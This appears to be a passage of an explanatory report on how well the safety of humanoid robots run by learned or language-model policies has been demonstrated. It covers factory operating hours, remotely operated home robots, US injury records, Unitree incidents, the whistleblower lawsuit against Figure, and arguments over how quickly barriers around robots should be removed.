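The record could grow quickly once Digit v5 starts work. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports a target of more than 20 hours a day, which is consistent with a battery that runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine minutes. A hundred such robots could log 3 million hours in about four years, though only the hours spent near people would count.

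### Other factories

Figure, the maker of Helix, reported in November 2025 that its Figure 02 humanoid had run for more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. The robot placed the parts in a welding fixture, and the machinery there is a reason to keep people out, so people may not have been nearby. Even if they were nearby the whole time and nobody was hurt, 1,250 hours would rule out only injury rates above about one per 420 hours.

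Gemini Robotics 2.5, the vision-language-action (VLA) model that packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz, is a clearer example of a large model driving the motion. Its success rate there does not measure how close the nearest worker was to the robot.

An ordinary manufacturing cell, with a fixed arm behind a light curtain, is probably the best place to start using a language model to control a robot. This would be a modest use of a model that can follow spoken requests, but the operator could learn how often the model fails without putting anyone at risk from the failures.

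Generative Bionics, an Italian company, wants its robots to work closer to people. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes its Gene.01 humanoid, which has independent safety-critical controls and a skin that senses force, pressure, contact, proximity and temperature. Such a skin could detect a hand that the robot's arm hides from its cameras. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard with the shipbuilder Fincantieri in early 2027, and expects a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030.

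### Homes and remote operators

In a home, people share the robot's space by default. They may include a toddler or a visitor who has never seen the robot, and no integrator has measured the distances between the robot and the people around it.

The humanoid maker 1X began taking orders for its home robot, NEO, in October 2025, at $20,000. 1X is training models to control NEO, but it also offers owners a remote operator for chores the robot can't yet do on its own. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO that month, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every task. A smooth demonstration under remote control is no evidence that the robot's own model is safe.

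Remote operation reduces some risks and adds others. An operator would probably see at once that a toddler shouldn't have a knife. But the operator sees the room through the robot's cameras, with a network delay, can't feel what the gripper is pressing against, and may lose the connection. A remote operator therefore can't substitute for a protective stop, and neither can a vision-language model (VLM) monitoring the camera feed.

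Operator control also complicates the statistics. Suppose a company reports 10,000 hours in homes without an injury, and operators controlled the robot for 8,000 of them. Only the other 2,000 hours would be evidence about the learned policy, and they would probably be the easier ones, since operators would tend to take over for difficult chores. Any company that reports hours in homes should separate those under operator control from those under the learned policy.

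Figure's trial of Helix 2.5 in rented homes is better evidence of autonomous work in unfamiliar rooms. But unless people are moving around during a tidying trial, it can't show how the robot behaves when a child runs into the room.

An intruder could also take control of a robot. Damion Shelton, Agility's co-founder and chairman, told a US Senate subcommittee in March that security researchers had found a vulnerability that allows remote takeover of a Chinese humanoid sold in the US for less than $20,000 (Shelton, 2026, *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). Agility competes with Chinese makers, so it benefits from the warning, but the danger is real for any robot with a network connection. The force and speed limits have to hold even when someone is trying to exceed them.

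### What the accident records contain

Official data on robot injuries mostly describe older machines. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved fixed robots that struck someone, often during maintenance. Nathan Sanders and colleagues searched OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents, 54 of them with fixed robots. Workers hurt by fixed robots typically lost fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while those hurt by mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

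Both periods ended before Google announced RT-2 in July 2023, so the numbers can't show whether language-model-driven robots are more or less dangerous than programmed ones.

They do show a weakness of barriers, since somebody eventually has to go inside. A technician freeing a jammed tote is within reach of the robot and may be looking at the tote instead. Technicians lock off the power to an ordinary arm before working near it, but a humanoid could fall without power, so something has to hold it up first. The VLA policies that Jang and colleagues tested moved even when the instruction was empty, so a robot with no task is not necessarily safe to approach.

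The US severe injury reports cover cases in which a worker is admitted to hospital, has an amputation or loses an eye. They leave out lesser injuries, such as a bruise from a clumsy handover, and near misses, such as a robot swinging past someone's head. Each report describes the accident in a short narrative, with no field for whether the robot was following a programmed path, a learned policy or a remote operator. The reports also don't record how many hours people spent near robots, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from them. They don't cover accidents in private homes.

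If a search of these reports for "humanoid" found nothing, that would be weak evidence of safety, because the robots are new, few have worked near people, and the reports aren't designed to find this kind of failure.

### Telling one kind of failure from another

Many of the best-known incidents with humanoids come from online videos, and their causes differ. In 2025, a Unitree H1 belonging to the robot-fighting company REK thrashed violently while hanging from a stand. REK's chief executive said the team had run a whole-body control policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. The learned policy failed because it kept making balancing movements in a situation it couldn't handle, but no language model was involved.

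Later that year, a video showed a smaller Unitree robot, the G1, kicking a man in the groin. The robot was copying his movements from a motion-capture suit, and he was standing too close. In both cases, a rule to keep people out of reach would have helped, while a better VLA would have made no difference.

To find the cause of an accident, an investigator needs three records from the moments before it: what the policy or operator commanded, what command reached the motors, and how the joints moved. If the policy's command was dangerous, the learned controller is at fault. If the joints did not follow the motor command, the likely cause is mechanical or electrical. If an operator had control, the investigator also needs to know what the operator could see and how old the image was. Robots that work near people should keep these records automatically, as aircraft do, because video rarely establishes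 the cause.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. He says Figure fired him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints", as quoted in Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025).

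Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull. He claims that impact tests on the Figure 02 produced more than twice the force needed to do so (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes him as a robot safety engineer with more than 20 years of experience, so he was in a position to judge such tests.

The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. Futurism reports that the gash in the steel door was a quarter of an inch deep, while Robotics & Automation News reports three-quarters. Either blow could have badly injured someone, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat second-hand details of the case with care.

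Figure rejected the allegations, telling CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his claims in court. The coverage dates from the days after the filing, before any court had tested either account.

Even if every allegation is true, the case is only partly about learned control. A motor strong enough to break a skull is dangerous under any software, and the remedy is a separate limit on force and speed. The refrigerator incident could have come from a bad policy output, a faulty sensor or a mistake by whoever was testing the robot. The complaint also raises the question of whether a company under commercial pressure will listen to its own safety staff. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) notes that investors had valued Figure at $39 billion two months before the suit. Outside certification is useful partly because the assessor doesn't work for the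 company.

### The case for going slowly, and the case against relying on it

Agility argues that the safest way to bring robots into homes is to start in factories, where the workers are trained adults and the tasks are known, so the company can state its assumptions and check them. It would then move to restricted areas, such as the back rooms of hospitals and shops, and only later to places open to the public. In the Senate statement, Shelton acknowledged that safety often lags behind technical ability, as it did with self-driving vehicles, and said the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data."

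Agility also says that developers should measure how well an AI safety model performs, including how reliably the system detects the model's failures, and should keep monitoring it after installation in case its performance drifts. This is the right standard, but to show publicly that it meets it, Agility would have to release figures such as the number of people Digit 5 failed to detect, the number of falls, and the hours it spent within a few metres of someone.

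The argument is weakest when it moves from one setting to another. A robot can work for years around adults in safety shoes without encountering a crawling child. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the company iMerit describes homes with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects, and argues that makers need a continuous loop in which every failure improves the system. Self-driving companies spent billions of dollars and more than a decade building such loops, and humanoid makers are about ten years behind them.

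iMerit supplies data for training AI, so it would profit if makers agreed. The point about demonstrations holds anyway. A polished video shows what a robot can do in good conditions, and even a live demonstration that runs for ten hours without an accident would rule out only rates above about one every three hours.

Cass is less convincing in arguing that a robot has to rely on collision avoidance only when an earlier decision has gone wrong. That is sometimes true, but people trip, back up without looking and reach for things they have dropped, and a robot that has made no mistake will still need to stop for them.

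Some makers share the critics' main concern. Daniele Pucci, chief executive of Generative Bionics, distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. Makers and critics mainly disagree about how much evidence a company should have before it removes the barriers, and the number of robots makes this urgent. Robotics & Automation News cites a Counterpoint Research projection that makers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If 50,000 robots each spent 2,000 hours a year near people and caused one injury every 100,000 hours, they would cause 1,000 injuries a year.

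Agility could gather some of the missing evidence before it removes any barriers. Employees already walk past Digit's enclosures all day. If the company ran the new detection system there and compared its output with a laser scanner's, it could count the people the system missed while the plexiglass still protected them.
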